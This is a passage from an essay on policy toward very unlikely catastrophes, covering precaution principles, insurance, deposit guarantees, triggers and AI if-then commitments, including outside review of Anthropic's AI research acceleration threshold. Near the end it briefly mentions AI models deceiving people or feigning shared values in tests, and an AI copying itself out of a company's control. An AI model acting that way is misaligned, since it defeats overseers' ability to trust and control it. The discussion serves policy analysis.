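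Any threshold also makes policy extremely sensitive to estimates close to it. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and a catastrophe would cause a loss of a billion units. If the estimated probability is just above the threshold, the narrow measure prevents an expected loss of 30,000 units at a cost of 2, but if the estimate is just below, the same measure counts as a waste of 2 units. Hanson wanted policies that don't depend on small disagreements about risk, but a threshold makes policy depend on them.

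Treating an event as impossible has strange effects on other choices too. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who does this will never bet on the event happening. They would refuse to pay a penny for a ticket worth a fortune if the catastrophe happened, and should be happy to sell such tickets for a penny.

### What courts allow

American courts let agencies ignore some very small risks as *de minimis*, or too trivial to matter legally. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. These are risks to one person, though, and a billion such drinks would kill one person on average.

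A federal appeals court set a stricter standard for environmental reviews in *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). An agency may leave out an accident's consequences only if the accident is so remote and speculative that its probability is effectively zero. Otherwise it must consider both how likely the accident is and how much harm it would do. The court ruled against the commission partly because the commission had not properly examined the consequences of fires in spent-fuel pools.

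Congress can also bar an agency from ignoring tiny risks. In 1987 the same court struck down the Food and Drug Administration's approval of two dyes, although the agency put the lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. The statute barred any colour additive that caused cancer, so the agency could not make an exception for these two. For catastrophes, the 2012 standard is more sensible than a fixed cut-off, because it stops an agency from dismissing a small probability before considering the size of the loss.

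### Mirror-image catastrophes

Another reply to the mugger is that tiny probabilities do matter, but exist on both sides of the decision. The philosopher Neil Manson made this argument in 2002 against what he called the *catastrophe principle*, under which the mere possibility that an activity leads to catastrophe is reason enough for precautions. For all anyone knows, the precaution itself will lead to a catastrophe in the long run. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain how this parallels a famous objection to Pascal, that God might punish people who believe only to avoid punishment.

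Suppose a measure costs c, has a probability a of averting a catastrophe with loss L, and has a probability b of causing an equally bad one. Its net benefit is

(a − b) × L − c

If the only evidence is that both outcomes are possible, there is no reason to think a is larger than b. The two catastrophes then cancel out, however large L is, and the measure uses resources for no expected benefit. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan similarly propose that a victim can discount the mugger's offer if there are many other, less noticeable chances of equally great rewards from not paying.

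This reply works only if the chances cancel almost exactly. If L is 10^30 and a exceeds b by only 1 in 10^20, the difference in expected value is still ten billion. So the symmetry argument works best alongside something like Hanson's answer, which keeps the imagined stakes from growing faster than the probability shrinks.

Evidence can break the symmetry by showing that one catastrophe has a more plausible cause than its mirror image. For example, craters and telescope surveys show that large asteroids do hit the Earth. But in 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a system able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. This mirror image has a plausible cause too, so a planner has to compare the two risks. A telescope survey is much easier to justify than a deflection system, because it gives warning of a collision without giving anyone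 the power to cause one.

The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. In the running example, if the risk of catastrophe is 1%, the narrow measure has the same expected benefit as a 0.3% chance of averting the whole loss. It is worth its cost as long as its chance of causing an equal catastrophe is below 0.28%. People can answer Manson by explaining how the danger would arise, how the measure would interrupt it, and why the measure is unlikely to backfire, but not by saying only that "it might happen".

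### The good outcomes a precaution might prevent

Precautions can also prevent extremely good outcomes. Rowell, in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020), argues that lawyers and regulators now study catastrophes carefully but systematically neglect rare, extremely good outcomes, such as curing cancer or eradicating mosquito-borne diseases. She attributes part of the neglect to *loss aversion*, people's tendency to care more about losses than equally large gains.

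Suppose the broad measure has a 0.5% chance of blocking a discovery worth 20,000. This doubles its expected cost from 100 to 200 and raises its break-even probability from 1.25% to 2.5%. A narrow measure should rarely have this problem, because it changes so little in the good case. Rowell's argument is therefore more a reason to prefer narrow measures to broad ones than a reason to do nothing.

An argument from enormous benefits can be abused in the same way as an argument from catastrophe. A company that promises boundless benefits if regulators leave it alone is using the mugger's method, with a reward in place of a threat. Regulators should apply the same test and ask how the benefit would come about and why the proposed regulation would prevent it.

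### When the argument behind a low estimate is wrong

People may give imagined disasters too much weight, but a very low estimate of a disaster's probability can also be too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied, among other things, that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

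Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the safety argument is sound, meaning that its theory, its model and its calculations are all correct. Either A is true or it isn't, so

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the figure that a safety report gives. The probability that matters for policy is P(X), which also includes the danger that remains if the argument is wrong.

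Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and arguments like the report's are wrong one time in a thousand.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is wrong | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |

In the last row, the true risk is 10,000 times the reported one. Making the calculation more precise wouldn't help, because even if the reported figure fell to zero, the overall chance would still be 1 in 100,000. A second argument would help a lot if it relied on different assumptions. If each argument fails one time in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail only one time in a million.

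Experts do make such mistakes. American scientists underestimated the energy of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. They expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb released 15.

The formula doesn't support every fear, though. If a safety argument fails, we return to what we would have believed without it, which may still be a very low probability. The mugger's threat has no known mechanism, and if we are wrong about magic, paying him could cause the deaths just as easily as refusing could. The formula also applies to precautions, because a promise that a measure can't backfire is only as reliable as the argument for it.

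Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that we sometimes have good reason to round extremely small probabilities down to zero, because our evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one from another. This is compatible with the view above, although the two seem to conflict. Rounding down makes sense for a threat somebody has just made up, where no evidence supports any particular figure, but much less sense for a danger that has a plausible mechanism and is ruled out by only one argument.

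### Principles for precaution

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein developed a *Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, a version of the precautionary principle meant to take catastrophes seriously without approving every precaution. In its modest form, regulators should consider the expected value of even a very unlikely catastrophe, including social harm beyond the immediate damage. In a stronger form, they should also pay a premium above the expected value, as people do when they buy insurance. Where nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein allows maximin in some cases, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. Regulators must still consider what a precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

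If the probability of catastrophe is 0.05%, the narrow measure prevents an expected loss of 1.5 and costs 2, so it fails the modest version. A premium of 50% would raise its value to 2.25 and justify it. At a probability of 0.01%, the premium would have to be about 570%. So the principle gives extra weight to catastrophes, but probability still matters unless the premium is enormous.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* starts from a dilemma that critics often raise. If the principle means only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, it is true but trivial. If it requires precautions against every scientifically plausible danger, it contradicts itself, because precautions can be dangerous too. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might prevent a climate catastrophe, but suddenly stopping could cause very rapid warming, so the strong version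 would both require and forbid the spraying.

Steel argues that requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't solve this, because the danger and the side effects of the precaution may both meet the requirement. Turner and Hartzell point out that a demanding standard of evidence also stops the principle from applying when the science is uncertain, which is when it is supposed to help.

Steel's solution is *proportionality*, which the review of his book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* divides into two requirements. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle must not recommend against a precaution it also recommends. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test. Efficiency is close to a minimal policy, the narrowest measure that still achieves the reduction in risk it was adopted for. But people can't use efficiency to choose between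 the narrow and broad measures in the running example until they have decided whether preventing 30% of the loss is enough.

Steel also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that resembles the case for narrow measures. Gardiner would use maximin only if nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, its cost is minimal, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel objects that nearly every decision rule gives the same answer in such easy cases. Critics such as Sunstein add that real policies usually involve hard trade-offs. This is a fair warning to anyone who recommends narrow measures, because finding a measure that is both cheap and effective is much harder than arguing for it afterward.

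### Asking underwriters to price imagined disasters

These principles still need at least a rough estimate of probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to produce such estimates for disasters caused by advanced AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would repeat the process regularly.

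The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. A 2024 exercise described a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of caesium-137 exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amount of explosive, the speed and direction of the wind, and the area the radioactive material would spread over. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack had ever happened.

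Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who use only past losses leave out the last two groups. Writing scenarios moves disasters out of the unimagined group, and underwriters then put figures on them. In a simple version of their model, the expected annual loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. A disaster that happens once in a thousand years and costs 10,000 has an expected loss of 10 a year. If the narrow measure prevented 30% of this for 2 a year, it would save 3 a year and be worth buying.

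They recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. This matters because a detailed story tends to sound more believable, although each added detail makes it less probable. If a scenario requires ten events in sequence, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, its probability is about 1 in 1,000. But many other stories could lead to the same disaster, so underwriters would also have to estimate the combined probability of all of them.

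The underwriters would have no record of past claims, so their figures would still be judgements, and two firms' figures might easily differ by a factor of ten. Even so, the method would make it harder to raise an alarm without explaining how the disaster would happen. Underwriters would need that explanation to set a price, so they couldn't price the threat of a mugger who had none to give.

### A thousand cheap measures

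A low cost makes it easier to accept a single measure without agreeing on a precise probability. But people can imagine far more disasters than governments can afford to prevent. A thousand measures that cost 2 each would cost 2,000, and as Martin and Pindyck's work implies, each payment leaves society poorer and makes the next one harder to afford.

Suppose a government lists 1,000 separate disasters. Each would cost 10,000, and for each there is a measure that costs 2 and prevents 30% of the loss. Twenty have a probability of 1% each, and the other 980 one in a million each. Buying every measure would cost 2,000 and prevent an expected loss of about 603. Buying only the twenty measures against the likelier disasters would cost 40 and prevent an expected loss of 600.

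So the government has to rank the disasters by probability, but the ranking can be crude. Suppose its advisers put the twenty likelier disasters at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, and the others at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. They would be wrong by a factor of ten about the first group and a hundred about the second, but would still choose the same twenty measures, because the break-even probability of 1 in 1,500 lies between their two estimates.

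## How can a measure be made to act only in the bad case?

The government with 1,000 possible disasters had to choose among its measures because each one cost 2 units whether or not its disaster came. It could afford many more if it paid for each one only when its disaster happened or became likely. Liability works this way, since only those who cause harm pay. So do some kinds of insurance, some government guarantees, and plans that bring in a stronger measure after a warning.

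### Insurance that sceptics sell

Hanson designed an insurance scheme for the case where machines suddenly take most people's jobs, a milder danger than foom. Most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so they could be in serious trouble even if the machines made the world much richer.

The scheme begins with a precise definition of the event, E. Hanson's example is a fall in labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a chosen date. Somebody takes an asset, A, that should keep its value whether or not E happens, such as a share in a global investment fund, and splits it into two certificates. If E happens by the chosen date, the certificate "A if E" becomes the share. Otherwise, "A if not E" does. Exactly one certificate will pay out, so the pair is always worth the same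 as the share, and the person who splits it takes no risk. Workers buy "A if E", and investors who think mass job loss unlikely buy "A if not E".

Suppose the share is worth $100 whether or not E happens, and traders estimate a 1% chance of E in the coming year. Ignoring interest, "A if E" should cost about $1 and "A if not E" about $99. A worker who spends $300 on "A if E" gets $30,000 in shares if E happens. If it doesn't, the worker gets nothing and the investors get a $100 share for each $99 they spent. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year.

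At a risk of 0.1%, the same cover would cost about $30. Someone who finds the risk far-fetched has little reason to object, because if the market agrees with them, the insurance is almost free, and if it doesn't, they can sell the insurance for what they consider a very good price. The bet about the pillow relied on disagreement, and it only moved money around and destroyed a pillow. Insurance can help both sides even if they agree about the odds, because a worker would need money much more after losing their wages.

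However, a $300 premium covers only one year's wages, and a worker replaced by a machine will probably not get the job back. A worker would need $750,000 in assets yielding 4% to replace $30,000 a year indefinitely, and the premium would be $7,500 a year, or a quarter of the wage. If automation raised yields to 20%, $150,000 would be enough, and the premium would fall to $1,500. Hanson suggests that workers build up their holdings gradually, which makes the scheme more affordable but leaves them with little cover if the event comes early.

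A measure can also fail to act in a bad case because of how it defines the event. If participation fell to 12%, or took eleven years to fall below 10%, the certificates would pay nothing, although most workers would be just as badly off. The pandemic bonds that the World Bank sold in 2017 had a similar problem. Investors earned high interest, but would lose some of their money to poor countries' health programmes if an outbreak met certain conditions. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds did not pay out because too few people died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

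It is less clear whether anyone would honour the certificates in the bad state. The scheme has an advantage over ordinary insurance, because the assets already exist and no insurer has to find the money when everyone claims at once. But courts would still have to enforce the claims. A government facing mass unemployment might tax the payouts heavily to support people who never bought certificates. Or a few owners of machines might control the government and ignore everyone else's claims. One reply is that owners of capital usually want courts to protect property, since their own wealth depends on it. This is plausible in an orderly transition, but much less so in a political upheaval, when workers would need the money most.

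The scheme would not work for extinction. A certificate that pays only if everybody is dead is worthless to its holder, so its price would be close to zero however likely extinction was. With a survivable disaster like mass job loss, the prices could at least give a warning. Hanson points out that the price of "A if E", divided by the price of the share, gives a running estimate of the chance of E. This estimate needs correction, because the share may not be worth the same if E happens as if it doesn't. If automation would double the share's value, a true probability of 1% would show up as about 2%.

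### Guarantees that nobody has to call on

Insurance compensates people after a disaster, but a guarantee can sometimes prevent one without anybody paying anything. The standard example is the bank run, which the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled in 1983. Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) explains the model with a simple numerical example.

A hundred people each have $1 to invest. The investment returns $2 if they leave it alone for two periods, but only $1 if they cash it in after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. People who dislike risk enough will give up part of the $2 in exchange for more than $1 if they are among the 25. A bank can arrange this by pooling everyone's money and offering each person a choice between $1.28 after one period and $1.813 after two.

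If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank cashes in 32 of its 100 units to pay them. The remaining 68 units grow to $136, which gives each of the other 75 depositors $1.813. That is more than $1.28, so they are right to wait.

But the bank can't tell who needs the money, so patient depositors can withdraw early too. If 60 people do so, the bank has to cash in 76.8 units. The remaining 23.2 grow to $46.40, or $1.16 for each person who waited, which is less than the $1.28 paid for withdrawing early. Anyone who expects more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw early does better to withdraw too. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying 78 people, and the other 22 get almost nothing. Depositors receive $100 in total instead of $168, even though the bank's investments were sound.

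Both outcomes are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. It makes sense for a depositor to wait if the others wait and to run if they run. Diamond observes that a newspaper story could start a run even if many depositors know it is false, because they may expect other people to act on it.

If the government promises every depositor the full $1.28 or $1.813, however many people withdraw, patient depositors do better by waiting whatever anyone else does, so only the 25 withdraw early. The bank pays everyone out of its own assets and the government pays nothing. Deposit insurance removes the bad equilibrium and leaves the good one unchanged, which makes it about as narrow as a policy can be, at least in the model.

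A bank could get the same result by announcing that it will close its doors after 25 withdrawals. Patient depositors would know that their $1.813 was safe and would have no reason to run. But unlike deposit insurance, this works only if the bank knows how many people will need money early. If the number turns out to be 30, five people who need their money can't get it.

The promise works only if people believe it. In a full run the bank would owe $128 and have only $100, so somebody would have to make up the difference. A private insurer might fail in the same crisis, or would have to keep so much cash in reserve that the banking system could no longer offer depositors such good terms. Diamond argues that governments have an advantage because they can tax people, including those who have just withdrawn their savings. But this power has limits. By 2008, the assets of Iceland's banks were worth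 roughly ten times the country's annual output, and when the banks collapsed, the national guarantee fund could not cover their foreign depositors.

A central bank's power to create money can make a promise even more convincing. In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might leave the euro, and the high interest they demanded made a crisis more likely. Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. The bank then announced that it would buy the bonds of troubled countries, with no limit set in advance, if they accepted certain conditions. Borrowing costs fell sharply, although the bank bought no bonds under the programme during the crisis. Opponents challenged the programme in Germany's constitutional court, and the European Court of Justice did not rule it lawful until 2015.

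Guarantees can also change behaviour when there is no crisis. Suppose a bank owes a depositor $1.813 and can choose between an investment that certainly pays $2 and a gamble with an equal chance of paying $3 or nothing. The safe investment leaves the bank's owners with about $0.19. The gamble leaves them with about $1.19 half the time and nothing otherwise, because the government pays the depositor if it fails. The owners make about $0.59 on average from the gamble, so they choose it, even though the total expected return falls from $2 to $1.50. Without the guarantee, depositors would have a reason to avoid such a bank. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the losses.

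Moral hazard contributed to the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which many lenders with insured deposits that were already close to failure made risky investments. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Governments try to limit moral hazard by supervising banks and making them hold capital. These rules apply every day, so a deposit guarantee combined with them is a broader policy than the guarantee alone.

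Supervision also encourages firms to take risks where the rules don't apply. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* describes how banks avoided regulation by setting up separate vehicles that used short-term loans to buy mortgage-backed securities. In the second half of 2007 the market for those loans collapsed. The vehicles were vulnerable to much the same kind of run as a bank, but deposit insurance did not cover their lenders.

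The main limitation of guarantees in catastrophe policy is that they can only prevent disasters that people bring about by expecting them. A promise to compensate everyone after an asteroid strike would not make the strike less likely. Guarantees are more promising for an arms race, where each side builds weapons because it expects the other to, but no outside government can guarantee the conduct of both sides.

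### Rules that barely touch most people

Some rules apply to everybody but make a noticeable difference only to people who would otherwise make a serious mistake. In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) call regulation *asymmetric paternalism* if it greatly helps people who make errors and does little or no harm to people who don't. Their examples come from retirement savings, consumer protection and family law.

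One such rule is a cooling-off period, which gives buyers a few days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman. Suppose 5% of buyers would regret the purchase and lose $200 each, and the delay costs every other buyer $1. For every 100 buyers, the rule saves $1,000 and costs $95. It would break even if only about one buyer in 200 would regret the purchase. People who disagree about what share of buyers act foolishly can therefore agree on the rule, just as people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can agree on a narrow measure.

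Camerer and colleagues wanted to give both opponents and supporters of regulation a disciplined way to weigh costs and benefits. This is easier for consumer choices than for catastrophes, because regulators can observe thousands of consumers and count their mistakes. In 2001, for instance, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared employees of a large American company before and after it began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically, with the option to opt out. Participation was 86% among the new staff, against 49% among people who had joined in the year before the change.

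The same study also found that, as a side effect, many of the new staff stayed at the default contribution of 3% of pay, in a low-risk fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Some of them would probably have saved more if the company had left them to choose. The default was less asymmetric than it looked, because it also influenced people who would have done well without it.

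Critics worry that mild rules lead to stronger ones. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the proposals of Camerer and colleagues and similar writers as ranging "from mild to downright intrusive". The later views of George Loewenstein, one of Camerer's co-authors, give this worry some support. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, places him among those who seem to favour coercive paternalism, and adds that even people who prefer mild measures might support bans if the evidence is very strong. But one author's change of mind is weak evidence that the mild rules caused the stronger ones. A legislature can still ask how much each new rule would burden people who don't need its help.

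The approach can also work for catastrophes when the danger comes from a small minority of people. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. The check barely affects most customers, but it denies a supplier to somebody trying to build a biological weapon. However, a determined person can look for a company that doesn't check, whereas careless buyers don't try to avoid cooling-off periods.

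### Strong measures that wait for a warning

A *trigger* is an observable event, chosen in advance, that switches on a stronger measure. Researchers who study deep uncertainty use triggers to build *adaptive plans*. Planners adopt a first measure now, list the signs they will watch, decide what reading of each sign will trigger action, and prepare that action in advance. The plan can then change without a new political argument.

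In the running example, suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1%, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the cases where the catastrophe is coming and in 5% of the cases where it isn't. In 10,000 cases, the catastrophe would be coming in 100, and the sign would appear in 80 of those. It would also appear in 495 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of the 575 warnings would be correct, so the probability of catastrophe after a warning is about 14%. Without a warning, it falls to about 0.2%.

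Upgrading from the narrow measure to the broad one is worthwhile at any probability above about 2%. So the group should upgrade after a warning and otherwise keep the narrow measure, even though 86% of warnings are false. This plan prevents 80% of the loss if the warning sign works and 30% if it doesn't. The expected saving is

0.8% × 8,000 + 0.2% × 3,000 = 70

The narrow measure costs 2, and the broad one costs 100 but is needed only 5.75% of the time. Using the narrow measure, and adding the broad one only when it is needed, has a net benefit of about 62, compared with 28 for the narrow measure alone and −20 for adopting the broad measure immediately.

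The table shows how this plan looks to people with different estimates.

| Policy | Net benefit at 0.1% | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow only | 1 | 28 | 298 |
| Broad now | −92 | −20 | 700 |
| Narrow now, broad if warned | −0.1 | 62 | 686 |
| The same plan with 1% false alarms | 4 | 66 | 689 |
| The same plan with 5% false alarms and warnings that come too late | −4 | 22 | 286 |

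The person at 10% gives up 402 by accepting the narrow measure instead of the broad one, but only about 15 by accepting the trigger. A trigger can therefore give people who want a broad measure most of what they want without imposing that measure on everyone now. Its largest regret across the range is about 15, against 93 for the broad measure, so it also does well under minimax regret. The broad measure is still slightly better under maximin.

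For the sceptic at 0.1%, the plan is slightly worse than doing nothing if it has 5% false alarms, because nearly all the warnings would be false. With 1% false alarms, it is better than the narrow measure alone. Someone who wants sceptics to accept a trigger should therefore focus on reducing false alarms, even though people who are more worried gain very little from this.

Timing matters more to everyone else, because a warning that comes too late leaves the plan with the cost of the broad measure and none of its benefit. At a probability of 1%, the plan's net benefit then falls to about 22, less than that of the narrow measure alone. The trigger is still worth adding if a correct warning has at least a 14% chance of arriving in time.

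Late warnings are also the main reason to keep the narrow measure. If warnings always arrived in time, doing nothing until warned would be worth about 58, and adding the narrow measure would gain only 4. If warnings always came too late, doing nothing until warned would lose about 6.

Some measures take so long to prepare that the trigger has to be very early. The Thames Barrier began working nearly thirty years after the 1953 flood that killed more than 300 people in England. Under its current plan for the estuary, the Environment Agency monitors the rise in sea level and other changes so that officials can decide on the next major defences decades before London needs them. They can do this because the sea rises fairly slowly and anyone can measure it. AI progress is much faster, and companies hold most of the evidence about it.

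### If-then commitments for AI

The best-known triggers in AI policy are *if-then commitments*, which Holden Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator names a dangerous capability in advance, along with the protections that any model with that capability would need. If the protections aren't ready in time, the developer delays developing or releasing the model.

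In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines somebody with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. A developer whose model can do this must reliably keep determined users from getting such help, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model. Until the developer can do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

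Karnofsky argues for the commitment in the same way that Hanson argues for narrow policies. People who expect the capability soon can expect the commitment to bring important protections soon, while those who think the capability will never arrive can expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

The testing is difficult, though, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to make and release a weapon with the model's help. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test is unlikely to have the dangerous capability, but a model that does well may not have it either, so these tests produce false alarms by design. They can also miss real dangers, because a model may show an ability only after somebody finds the right instructions or gives it better tools. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that protections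 start when tests suggest the capability is near.

He also acknowledges that voluntary commitments won't stop companies from racing towards large profits. The commitments may even include an escape clause that lets a company drop its safeguards if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. They also suit sudden dangers better than harms that build up through many small incidents, where there may be no single capability to watch for.

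### How the AI triggers have fared

Some of these triggers have worked roughly as intended. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted before they were certain, as a buffer is meant to ensure. But both could still release their products, so these cases are not much evidence of what a company would do if acting on a trigger were very expensive.

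Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a harder test. The danger is that AI could speed up AI development so much that people can no longer understand and control it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that an Anthropic model able to replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would an observed or expected doubling in the pace of progress, if AI plausibly accounted for much of the doubling and the trend seemed likely to continue.

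Outside reviewers questioned the company's assessments several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey and for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. In an August report, Anthropic estimated the speedup at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unpublished version of that report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

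The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either organisation's measurements. With a sharp threshold, policy can depend on a gap that small, which is what Hanson wanted to avoid. A commitment with several steps, each slightly stronger than the last, would make policy less sensitive to such small differences.

On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) strengthened the case for a doubling. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and also interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. The next day, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically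 accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

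Acting on expectations reduces the risk of responding too late. By the time tests show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the prospectus that it had identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. In the running example, a company that waits for test results risks getting the plan worth 22 instead of the one worth 62.

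The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check an expectation. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic did use its discretion to declare the threshold met, which a company trying to avoid its commitments would be unlikely to do. But investors can sue over risks omitted from a prospectus, which gives companies a legal reason to disclose generously there, so this is only modest evidence that a company would be as forthcoming elsewhere.

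It is also unclear how much the trigger would change. Zinner reports that, under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review. None of these steps is a pause. The policy recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. In the running example's terms, the trigger activates a somewhat stronger narrow measure, while the broad measure still depends on the company's rivals.

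Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original October prospectus in much the same way. On this reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. It could still choose to delay a model by itself, but other people can rely less on a delay left to a company's discretion than on one it has committed to in advance.

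### Will anyone stop when the trigger is met?

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, describes conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive people or pretends to share their values. AI models have since done such things, or come close, and companies have not paused. The post argues that companies should now act as if they had made those commitments.

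The 2020 triggers may also have been poor ones. If a model's deception in a test did not lead to disaster, a pause at that point may have been a false alarm. But people can say this about any trigger after the fact, and a commitment does little to constrain people who reinterpret it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Since nobody made these promises in 2020, the post is better evidence that standards shift over time than that companies break their word.

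A related objection is that triggers encourage developers to go right up to the danger. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* discusses a treaty that would take effect once advanced AI systems showed certain dangerous capabilities, and raises the worry that countries would race to that point and hope they could stop there. This worry is serious if the dangerous capability could appear suddenly, or if stopping takes longer than the time left. Setting the trigger earlier helps with both problems, but it also produces more false alarms, which gives sceptics less reason to agree to it.

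Several companies may also have to stop together. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that each company's triggers apply to its own models and usually to one type of hazard at a time. There is no shared plan for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, or for an AI model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. Governments, cloud providers and rival developers might have to start discussing such an event while it was happening.

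Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a collective disaster. When players didn't know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. If AI developers are similarly unsure where the danger begins and what their rivals will do, each has less reason to hold back. The games involved modest sums of money, so we can't infer from them how large companies would behave, but the companies' incentives to keep going are surely stronger.

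The paper's remedy is a public *Scenario Response Registry*. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps, and test them in drills. Participants might also post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

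The registry would cost little if no catastrophe was coming, and Mengesha thinks that transparency alone might improve coordination substantially. The bonds would do more to make a promise credible, but somebody would have to rule on whether a company had met its trigger. Given the dispute over 1.97, that authority would need access to the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and triggers wide enough that a small measurement error didn't decide who lost their money.

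## How would liability aimed only at catastrophe work?

A company that has to pay for the harm its products cause has a reason to be careful, even if no regulator knows which precautions it should take. If a car maker expects to pay for every crash that bad brakes cause, it will fit good brakes and keep looking for better ones. Nobody has to agree beforehand on how likely the brakes are to fail, and if they never fail, the company pays nothing. This makes liability a natural candidate for a narrow policy.

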